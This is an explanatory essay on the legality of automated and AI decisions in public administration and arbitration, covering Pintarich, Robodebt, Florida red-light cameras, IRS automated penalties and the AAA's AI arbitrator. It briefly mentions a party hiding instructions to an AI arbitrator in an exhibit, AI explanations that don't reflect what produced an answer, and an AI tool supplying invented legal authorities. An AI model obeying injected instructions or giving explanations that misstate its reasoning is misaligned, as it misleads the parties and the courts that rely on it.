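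Staff can also catch errors without a complaint if they have other information. A child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a program to estimate the risk to children whom callers had reported. A technical fault made it show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when its score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. The staff also had the family's records and the caller's account.

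However, overruling software doesn't always improve the decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendations on releasing defendants before trial. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have. The other 10% did better, and they appear to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have.

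A company therefore can't prove that its review is meaningful just by showing that staff overturn, say, 5% of decisions. According to PPC Land's summary of the Dutch regulator's draft guidance, reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must use it when they should. They also need enough time and a way to hear from the person affected. An employee who sees only Ines's fraud score can do little except agree with it, but could learn about the closed bridge by phoning her.

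Human review need not take much staff time when serious penalties are rare. Uber argued that the Dutch fine was disproportionate because the company had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is about one driver every three days, few enough that one employee could easily have reviewed every case.

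## When a public body's automated decision is legally valid

Ines had accepted the ride-hailing company's terms before it penalised her. Tax offices and traffic police don't need consent, because a statute gives a particular official the power to assess the tax or issue the fine. If software makes the decision instead, someone can challenge the result by arguing that the statute doesn't let the official leave it to a machine. That argument can succeed even if the result was correct.

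### Passing on a delegated power

In common-law countries, a person or body that receives a power from the legislature normally can't delegate it to anyone else. The legislature presumably chose them for a reason, such as expertise or accountability to voters.

The English Court of Appeal applied this rule against sub-delegation in *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953). Local boards had a statutory power to discipline dockworkers, but the London board left suspensions to its port manager. He suspended several men, and the court held that the suspensions had no legal effect because the board had no right to hand its power to him.

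The rule has exceptions. A statute can expressly allow an official to delegate. Courts also accept that a minister's staff can usually act in the minister's name. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a senior civil servant requisitioned a factory during the war. The court upheld the requisition because ministers couldn't personally make the thousands of decisions that statutes assign to them, and because the minister remained answerable to Parliament for what the staff did.

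An official can also get help preparing a decision. An official who uses a spreadsheet to add up someone's income hasn't delegated anything to it.

Ignoring these limits can have consequences decades later. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the 1975 convictions of Gerry Adams, the former leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, for trying to escape from detention without trial. The statute required the Secretary of State to consider Adams's detention personally, but a junior minister had done it, so the detention was unlawful.

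The reasoning in *Carltona* applies only partly to software. Computers help with large numbers of decisions, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a program just as for a clerk. But the court assumed that the minister would choose a suitably senior official who would think about the case.

### A letter that nobody had read

The judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) disagreed about whether a decision requires someone to think about the case. Joseph Pintarich had filed several tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest.

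The Commissioner of Taxation had the power to cancel the interest and had delegated it to his deputies. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, had permission to use that power in a deputy's name. He spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich had to pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank.

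Celantano typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that he didn't read before it went out. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him money, and he paid on time. In May 2015 the tax office demanded about A$345,000 for the rest of the interest, and it later told him that it had sent the letter in error.

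All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two votes to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that cancelling the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so nobody had decided to cancel it, despite what the letter said. He mistakenly believed that he couldn't cancel more than A$75,000 without a senior colleague's approval.

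The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and make people less sure of official letters. They thought the situation "unlikely to arise very often", and pointed out that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter didn't match what its officer had decided.

Justice Kerr disagreed. He reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter, received the wrong text from a typist and signed it unread, he could hardly have denied afterwards that it was a decision. Kerr would have considered whether the letter came from the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Some official-looking acts, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher, would still have no legal effect. But Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, and nothing had warned Pintarich that the letter was a mistake. Kerr also noted that the bank might not have made the loan without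 the letter.

His wider concern was that requiring a mental process would put existing government decisions in legal doubt, because departments already used software for bulk decisions and involved people only if someone asked for a review. An agency could disown a computer's generous answer, and a citizen could argue that a computer's demand for money had never taken effect. People might also find it harder to challenge a computer's refusal, because Australian judicial review statutes mostly let them challenge a "decision".

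The majority's ruling is narrower than that. It concerned the power to cancel interest, and the two judges accepted that their description of what a decision is might not suit every legal issue. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

The tax office's best argument is that officials can spend public money only as the law allows, so a template error shouldn't cost the public A$335,000. Kerr's approach would not have made every such error permanent. Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a seriously flawed decision as invalid and make it again, but the tax office chose not to rely on that rule. Using the rule seems better than letting an agency deny that it decided anything, because a court can examine what went wrong.

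Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the tax office couldn't go back on a statement he had relied on. The court refused to consider these arguments because he had not raised them at trial.

### Statutes that adopt a computer's decision

A legislature can avoid the problem in *Pintarich* by "deeming" a computer's output to be an official's decision, so that courts must treat it as one. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. Under a similar rule in Australian social security law, the head of the department can arrange for a computer program to make decisions and is then treated as having made them.

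Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make decisions on state benefits. If the computer refuses a pension, the refusal counts in law as the minister's, even if no one in the department knows about it yet.

These statutes resolve the objections about delegation and mental processes, but a decision made under them can still be wrong. If the law entitles a widow to £90 a week and the computer awards her £70, she can appeal, just as she could if a clerk had made the mistake. Australian migration law also lets the minister replace a computer's visa decision with a more favourable one if the program was malfunctioning.

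Germany limits which decisions a computer can make alone. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, sets two conditions for a fully automated administrative act, the German term for an official decision in an individual case:

1. A legal provision must permit the automation.
2. The authority must have neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment".

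Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to close an unlicensed café or give its owner another month. A margin of assessment is freedom in applying a loosely defined standard, such as when deciding whether an exam answer is good enough. Setting a fee that depends only on a car's engine size involves neither.

Ludwigs and Velling note that section 35a took effect on 1 January 2017, as part of a law to modernise taxation. German tax offices can issue assessments automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. A taxpayer can provide a reason by explaining something unusual in a free-text box on the return.

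Authorities must also consider relevant facts that their software would miss. A bill published by the Landtag of Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, contains both section 35a and this duty. If a resident writes that her car burned out in March, the authority must consider this even if its form has no field for fires.

German law would probably have treated Pintarich better. An administrative act there takes effect with the content that the authority communicates to the recipient. The authority can correct obvious slips and can sometimes withdraw an unlawful act, but before withdrawing a benefit it must consider whether the recipient reasonably relied on it. An automated act that breaches section 35a is unlawful, but it normally stays in force until the authority or a court sets it aside, so someone who ignores it could end up having to pay.

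### Traffic tickets prepared by a contractor

A public body that buys an automated system often hands part of the work to the company that runs it. Two Florida cities did this with red-light cameras. Both hired American Traffic Solutions, and in both a police employee approved each case by clicking an "Accept" button.

Eric Arem challenged a ticket from the first city, Hollywood. Under the city's contract, the company made "the initial determination" that an image showed a violation, and it sent the city only the images it thought were good enough. After an officer clicked "Accept", the company mailed the car's owner a notice. If the owner didn't respond, the company issued a formal ticket with a computer-generated copy of the officer's signature, though the officer never saw the ticket.

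In *City of Hollywood v. Eric Arem* (2014), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal held that the city had improperly delegated its police powers to a private company that screened red-light camera images. Florida law allowed only law enforcement officers and trained traffic officers to issue these tickets. An agent could "review" the images first, but the company was in effect deciding whom to prosecute, and the officer merely went along with it. The ticket was void from the start, so the case against Arem ended without the court deciding whether he had run the light.

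Luis Torres Jimenez made a similar argument about a ticket from the second city, Aventura, and lost. He didn't deny turning right on red where a sign prohibited it. The Florida Supreme Court held in *Jimenez v. State* (2018) that a contractor could sort images under the city's written guidelines, as long as a trained officer then decided whether there was probable cause for a ticket. The two programs differed in ways that a driver would never notice:

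| | Hollywood | Aventura |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided which images to discard | The contractor, using its own judgement | The contractor, following detailed city guidelines |
| What happened to doubtful images | The contractor could hold them back | The contractor had to send them to the police |
| What the officer did | Accepted the contractor's choice, in the court's view | Examined the photographs and video, and rejected about a third |
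| What happened to the ticket | The court dismissed it | The court upheld it |

One guideline in Aventura defined where an intersection begins. The contractor had suggested four boundaries, and the city chose the painted stop line. Someone reviewing a photograph then only had to check whether the front tyres had crossed that line before the light turned red.

Each month the contractor sent about 5,000 images to the police and set about 3,000 aside. Officers approved 65% to 70% of those they received, which suggests 3,250 to 3,500 tickets a month. In *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez*, which the Supreme Court upheld, Florida's Third District Court of Appeal stressed that the officer carried out a full professional review and didn't "merely acquiesce" in the contractor's view.

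*Jimenez* is weaker authority on delegation than it first appears, because Jimenez had dropped his argument about delegated police powers by the time he reached the Supreme Court. The judges mainly interpreted the word "review" in the statute. All seven agreed on the result, but only three supported the main opinion. The court disapproved *Arem* only where the two decisions conflict, so a Florida city still can't let its contractor decide who gets a ticket.

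Jimenez also complained that the guidelines let some offenders escape. The judges compared him to a speeding driver who objects that the police didn't stop everyone else. In a later case about Aventura's cameras, Florida's Third District Court of Appeal added that the guidelines were instructions to a contractor, not traffic laws, so they could differ from city to city.

That reasoning works because the contractor's errors in discarding images could only help drivers. If a city used the same system for housing applications, and software discarded those that looked ineligible, every wrongly discarded application could leave someone without a home. An officer who reviewed only the remaining applications would never discover the mistakes.

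### A penalty that no supervisor approved

Legislatures have sometimes exempted automated decisions from a check that applies to officials. Under American tax law, an employee of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) who proposes a penalty generally needs a supervisor's written approval. Congress introduced this rule in 1998 to stop staff from threatening unjustified penalties to make taxpayers settle. The rule doesn't apply to a penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

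In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (reproduced in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty*, 2019), a Minnesota couple had claimed a deduction of $87,648 on the theory that US currency isn't "lawful money". An IRS program detected a mismatch between their return and other records and sent them a letter proposing $13,832 in extra tax and a 20% penalty of $2,766. They didn't reply, and a month later the program issued a formal notice for the same amounts without any IRS examiner having reviewed the penalty.

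The Tax Court held that the penalty fell within the exception because the program only had to check whether the couple had understated their tax by more than a set amount and then multiply by 20%. No employee had considered the penalty, so it couldn't have been used as a bargaining chip. The judge added that applying the approval rule would mean identifying the computer's "immediate supervisor", which the judge considered absurd.

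The couple's other arguments were hopeless, and the judge fined them $12,500 for making them. But the program's figures were wrong, because it had worked out the tax on all the income in other people's reports without allowing for what the couple had themselves declared. The mistake came to light only after they had gone to court. The IRS then admitted it and reduced the extra tax to $12,220 and the penalty to $2,444.

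The exception depends on the taxpayer not replying. If the couple had answered the first letter, an examiner would have considered their reply, and IRS procedures would then have required a supervisor to approve the penalty. The exception saves staff time, but people who don't reply because they have moved or don't understand the letter miss a human review that others get.

The Tax Court has since applied *Walquist* to a penalty that seems to involve more than arithmetic. Parker Tax Publishing's *No Supervisory Approval Needed for Assessment of Penalties Under Sec. 6721(e)* (2023) describes a penalty against Piper Trucking for "intentional disregard" of its duty to file wage forms. According to Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty*, a computer program determined the penalty after the company failed to answer a letter. The program could calculate the amount,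 but a missing reply is poor evidence of intention, since the letter may never have arrived.

Such cases affect many people. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024), a set of proposals to Congress from an independent office within the IRS, the IRS imposes penalties electronically in the "significant majority of cases".

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people who had often not been overpaid. The system compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual figures their employers had given the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

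That method gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. For example, Mei earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and records earnings of A$1,000 in each, including those when she was unemployed. It then calculates that her benefits were overpaid.

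To avoid the debt, Mei had to prove the system wrong, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had closed years before. Agency staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, while the new system, at its busiest, sent about that many letters in a week.

Under Australian law, Mei's benefits depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight, and she owed money only if the agency had overpaid her. An average of her earnings couldn't prove an overpayment. The government also had no right to make her disprove a debt it had no adequate evidence for. It conceded the point in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

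The law that treated a computer's decisions as the department's couldn't make the scheme lawful. It allowed a computer to make any decision that the head of the department could lawfully make, but neither the head nor a clerk working by hand could lawfully have created a debt from an average.

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of a class action over the scheme. Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to repay that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay an additional A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, after a royal commission uncovered evidence that officials had known of the legal problem years earlier.

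The royal commission also recommended a general legal framework for automated government decisions, and the government consulted on it until January 2025. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform requires Australian federal agencies and larger companies to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or help make using personal information.

### New powers to automate decisions

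Austria's current law resembles the majority's view in *Pintarich*. A human must approve every written decision by an authority. According to the explanatory notes to a 2026 government bill, fully automated systems are incompatible with this requirement for an official act of will in each case. The government expects such systems to make procedures much more efficient, so the bill would permit them by adding a section 18a to Austria's administrative procedure law.

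The digital rights group epicenter.works accepts part of this plan. In its open letter *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, it says that full automation can make sense for large numbers of low-risk decisions that follow clear rules. It objects that the bill pays too little attention to the difference between rule-based systems and large language models.

In an annex, epicenter.works' *AVG* asks parliament to exclude decisions that involve discretion, weighing evidence or balancing fundamental rights, such as those on asylum and social assistance. It also says the bill is too vague in requiring the authority to have a "determining influence" on the system. An authority that writes every rule in a program clearly has such an influence, but it is much less clear whether one that gives a language model a page of instructions does.

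Germany is also looking for more ways to automate decisions. In October 2025, the federal government adopted its *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)*, which plans a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts. The industry association Bitkom welcomed the plan. A new law could permit automation in more fields, which would meet the first condition in section 35a. Relaxing the second condition, on discretion, would be a much bigger change.

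### When software exercises discretion

Discretion is difficult for ordinary software because the law usually requires officials to consider each case. Suppose a council "may waive a late fee if it considers this fair", and a woman misses the deadline because she was in hospital for four days. The council programs its system to waive the fee only for hospital stays of a week or more. English courts let public bodies adopt policies of this kind, but they must still be willing to listen to someone with something new to say. The council does not meet this requirement if it leaves the decision to a program that can't take into account a letter from her explaining her circumstances.

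In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 964 jobseekers whose welfare payments an automated process had cancelled. Parliament had amended the law in 2022 so that officials could choose whether to cancel payments in such cases. But the software wasn't changed, and it kept cancelling payments for about two years without anyone making that choice.

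An AI system built on a language model could read the woman's letter, compare her situation with earlier cases and explain why it would waive her fee. That largely answers the complaint about rigid rules, but it strengthens the objection about delegation. When a program applies a one-week rule, someone at the council chose that rule and can defend it. If the model decides that four days in hospital is a good enough excuse, the council's staff may have chosen only the model.

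The deeming statutes might solve this, since a language model is a computer program in the ordinary sense. A court could read the British act of 1998 literally and accept an AI system's decision about someone's benefits. It could also conclude that Parliament was thinking of programs that apply fixed rules, and would have been more explicit if it had meant to hand over judgement. A 2004 report by Australia's Administrative Review Council, which Kerr referred to, advised that systems that make decisions by themselves would generally suit only decisions without discretion. The narrower reading seems safer for decisions that can leave someone without an income.

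Even when a statute clearly permits automated decisions, a court must be able to check how an official used their discretion. It may set aside a refusal if the official ignored something important, such as a doctor's note, or considered something irrelevant, such as the applicant's accent. An AI system can write a sensible explanation that doesn't reflect what produced its answer. A council could test whether an applicant's nationality affected a refusal by, for example, changing only that detail and running the case again many times. If it can't show that nationality made no difference, it will struggle to defend the refusal.

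Most public bodies will therefore want AI systems to recommend and officials to decide. The official must actually make the decision, as in Aventura. Otherwise a court could treat the recommendation as the decision, much as the EU's Court of Justice did with SCHUFA's credit scores.

A council could reduce its officials' work by letting the system grant fee waivers automatically and sending every proposed refusal to an official. Applicants who get a waiver seldom sue. But the council would still need legal authority for the automatic waivers because it would be giving up public money, and an auditor might object even if no applicant did.

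## When parties can agree to be bound by an AI arbitrator

A council needs a statute before it can leave decisions to software, but two private parties can agree by contract to arbitration, in which someone they choose decides their dispute and they accept the result. For example, a builder and a roofer might put an arbitration clause in their contract. If they later disagree over $60,000 and the arbitrator orders the builder to pay, the roofer can ask a court to confirm the award. Once the court does, officials can seize the builder's money as if a judge had made the order.

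In Hohfeld's terms, the agreement gives the arbitrator a power over both sides, and courts barely review how the arbitrator uses it. In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan noted that a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award normally stands. People who agree to arbitration therefore agree to obey a decision that may be wrong, so arbitration is the clearest test of whether they can choose to be bound by a machine's judgement.

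### How the AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association opened an AI arbitrator to users on 3 November 2025. The association limited it to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide without a hearing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to the law firm Travers Smith, the association had trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

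The roofer's claim would go through five steps, which the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes:

1. The roofer and the builder upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises this material, and each side checks the summary and corrects any mistakes.
3. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of issues. Both sides can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
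4. The AI analyses the main issues, and the human arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it if necessary, then finalises and issues it.

Neither side sees the AI's analysis of the main issues or its draft award.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), both sides consent to "have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises. The association says that a human arbitrator always decides the case, but an arbitrator who starts with a finished decision, as the police officers in Florida and Uber's reviewers in Kraków did, has a different job from one who starts with the evidence.

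Both sides must opt in to the AI arbitrator, or the case goes to ordinary arbitration. They can also choose a non-binding award. Until an update in July 2026, a software fault made new filings default to a binding award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes*. Nobody should give up the right to go to court because of a default setting, even though the other side still had to agree to the process.

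The association has since extended the service to commercial disputes, still with two parties and no hearing. It accepts only claims for money and does not offer binding awards in California. The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster. These figures probably rest on few cases. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree. It would be more useful to know how often the human arbitrators reject the outcome in the AI's draft.

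### Laws that require a human arbitrator

Having a human issue the award avoids a problem in several countries whose law requires or assumes a human arbitrator. Under article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, only a natural person can act as an arbitrator. But according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), a French court could still annul an award that a human signed but an AI decided. Dutch and Spanish law refer to arbitrators as natural persons. In England, an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends with the arbitrator's death, a rule that is hard to apply to software.

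The French requirement is a rule for domestic arbitration, and the code does not list it among those that also apply to international cases. Two foreign companies arbitrating in Paris may therefore have more freedom. The US Federal Arbitration Act refers to "arbitrators" without defining them, so an American court would have to decide whether a decision by software alone counts as arbitration.

If the law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, an agreement to be bound by an AI's decision might still be enforceable as an ordinary contract. People who sell a company often agree to accept an accountant's valuation of it, and English courts normally hold them to the figure. A builder and a roofer could similarly promise to pay whatever sum a program calculates. To enforce that promise, the winner would have to sue for breach of contract, without the quick confirmation that an arbitral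 award receives.

The difference matters most when the loser's assets are abroad. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member countries, courts must generally enforce foreign arbitral awards. They can refuse if a party couldn't present its case, if a court where the arbitration took place has annulled the award, or if the tribunal or procedure departed from what the parties agreed. If the parties agreed to an AI arbitrator and got one, the loser would have a weak argument that the procedure departed from their agreement. But a court can also refuse to enforce an award that violates its own country's public policy, and the parties can't waive that by contract. If a builder lost but kept all its money in a country whose judges insist on human decision-makers, it might never have to pay.

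### The claim that an arbitrator used ChatGPT

The Federal Arbitration Act lets a court annul an award for four main reasons: corruption or fraud, an arbitrator's evident partiality, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, and an arbitrator exceeding their powers. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that parties can't add to this list by contract. The list doesn't include the use of AI, so a party who objects to AI has to base the objection on one of these grounds.

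LaPaglia, a customer of the online games shop Steam, lost an arbitrated competition claim against Steam's owner, Valve, and then argued in *LaPaglia v. Valve* that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers. *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* (Reynolds) reports that the arbitrator issued his award in January 2025, just after the Christmas holidays and 15 days after the final written arguments. He had also combined LaPaglia's claim with those of 22 other customers, allegedly without consent (Esports Legal News, 2025).

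The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) describes the main arguments. LaPaglia pointed out that the award mentioned horror elements on the children's games platform Roblox, which nobody had raised in the arbitration. His lawyer's clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI wrote the paragraph mentioning them, and it answered that the wording suggested AI. The contract called for "a neutral arbitrator" and a written decision with reasons, which LaPaglia took to mean that a human had to decide. He compared the case to ones in which courts had annulled awards because an unqualified impostor sat on the panel.

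Valve replied that ChatGPT's opinion was his only real evidence. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned his arbitration lawyer for submitting citations that an AI had made up.

ChatGPT's guess proves very little, since people write awkward paragraphs too. LaPaglia's better complaint was that the Roblox passage relied on facts from outside the case. The parties have no chance to answer such facts, whether the arbitrator got them from a chatbot or from browsing. LaPaglia would still have had to show that the passage affected the result.

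On 9 December 2025, the federal judge dismissed the case without deciding these issues, because it raised no question of federal law and the amount in dispute did not exceed the $75,000 threshold for such cases. The same threshold will keep many other small consumer awards out of federal court, so state courts may have to decide these issues first.

### The award with invented authorities

In the Quebec case, the operator of a care centre claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the operator's side had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice of the dispute. The only authorities he cited for his own reasoning were a scholarly article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed.

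Sheehan annulled the award in April 2026 and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator. The health authority argued that AI use was not among the grounds for annulment in Quebec's code. Sheehan agreed, but held that the parties had not received the procedure they had agreed on. They had picked an arbitrator from a list of ten people and could expect that person to decide the case. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations confidential. In addition, they often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to write out their reasons. Sheehan concluded from the invented legal authorities that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority.

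That inference is debatable. According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told a trade publication that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for more authorities, which he did not check. If so, the AI did not decide the case. The result may have been right, since Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement. But an arbitrator who never opens the judgments he cites can't know whether they support him, and the parties couldn't tell what he had really relied on. Annulling the award was therefore reasonable even if Jeanniot's account is true.

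The ruling lets arbitrators use research assistants, translation software and AI tools, as long as they remain responsible for the decision. Sheehan added that an award might survive if the AI's part was small or concerned a minor point. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that the Quebec rule closely resembles the New York Convention's rule on agreed procedure, and that most courts applying the convention also require a serious defect. In England, the losing side would have to show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity.

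The American Arbitration Association's system drafts the entire award, which is more than Jeanniot admitted to, but its users have agreed to this. Sheehan compared the procedure the parties had chosen with the one they got, so their consent resolves most of the objection. It might not resolve his concern about public confidence in arbitration, which involves more people than the two parties.

The parties' consent to the AI's draft also depends on the human review that the rules promise. If an arbitrator signs the draft after looking at it for two minutes, the parties, much like those in Quebec, have not received the procedure they chose. They would struggle to prove this because they never see the draft. A record of the arbitrator's changes and working time, which a court could inspect, would help both losing parties who suspect a cursory review and arbitrators who reviewed the draft properly.

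### Agreeing before or after the dispute

If a builder and a roofer agree to use an AI arbitrator after a dispute arises, they know how much money is at stake and whether the case depends on a witness. If they agree to it in their original contract, they don't yet know either of these things. Two businesses can reasonably take that risk, but a consumer who accepts standard terms has usually not thought about it.

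The phone company that wanted its AI to set customers' charges might also want an AI arbitrator to hear customers' complaints. American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses in consumer contracts. If the clause mentioned only "an arbitrator", a customer could reasonably argue that the term meant a human. If it clearly mentioned AI, the customer would probably have to show that the clause was unconscionable to escape it.

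Under a 2013 EU directive, a consumer's agreement to take a complaint to an out-of-court body is not binding if it was made before the dispute arose and would stop the consumer from going to court.

Consumer cases would suit the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator well, because under the association's consumer rules an arbitrator decides claims of $25,000 or less on documents alone unless a hearing is necessary (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor). The association currently offers the AI arbitrator only for commercial and construction cases, but the July update added questions about whether a party is a homeowner. Shopping agents could weaken consent further, because terms recorded under the Legal Context Protocol can name a dispute forum that the user never considers.

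California lawmakers have considered a bill, SB 574, that would stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Companies could challenge such a law by arguing that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules that single out arbitration for worse treatment.

For consumers, a better rule would let the company bind itself in advance but let the customer see the result before deciding whether to accept it. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service works this way. Its final decision binds a bank only if the customer accepts it, and a customer who doesn't can still sue.

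### Cheaper decisions and their price

*The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, by the American Arbitration Association, argues that parties spend too much time organising records and framing issues, and often wonder whether a dispute is worth the cost. If a roofer were owed $20,000 and arbitration cost $8,000, a 40% saving would reduce the cost to $4,800. Some people would then bring claims they would otherwise abandon. The saving would not help a customer disputing a $500 phone bill, who would need a far cheaper process, perhaps one with no human at all.

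The summaries also let both sides correct the AI's account before anyone decides. In ordinary arbitration, the roofer may learn only from the final award that the arbitrator misunderstood the claim, when it is usually too late to correct the mistake.

That protection ends before the AI's analysis, which is the most important part. If the analysis depends on a point that neither side raised, the parties can't respond to it. In *P v D* (2019), an English court set aside an award because the tribunal relied on a finding that nobody had put to the relevant witness. Without hearings, nobody can question witnesses at all, which is a serious problem if the roofer and the builder remember a phone call differently. The software also makes mistakes. The July release notes list a known fault in which a summary page may indicate that the claimant submitted no position statement when they did. A hurried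 arbitrator might miss this error, though a careful one would notice it. A dishonest party could also hide instructions to the AI in an exhibit.

An AI arbitrator trained on past awards can pick up the habits of the people who wrote them. If arbitrators have tended to doubt small subcontractors with untidy paperwork, the system may do the same. A shared system could repeat that bias in thousands of cases, while a biased human arbitrator affects only their own. However, the system is easier to test for bias than a human arbitrator, because testers can rerun cases with one detail changed.

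The discipline of writing reasons is the hardest thing to recover once lost. An arbitrator who reads a polished draft instead of writing one may never discover that an argument fails when written out. The association could reduce this risk by having arbitrators record a provisional decision, with brief reasons, before they see the AI's analysis, though this would use up some of the time the system saves.
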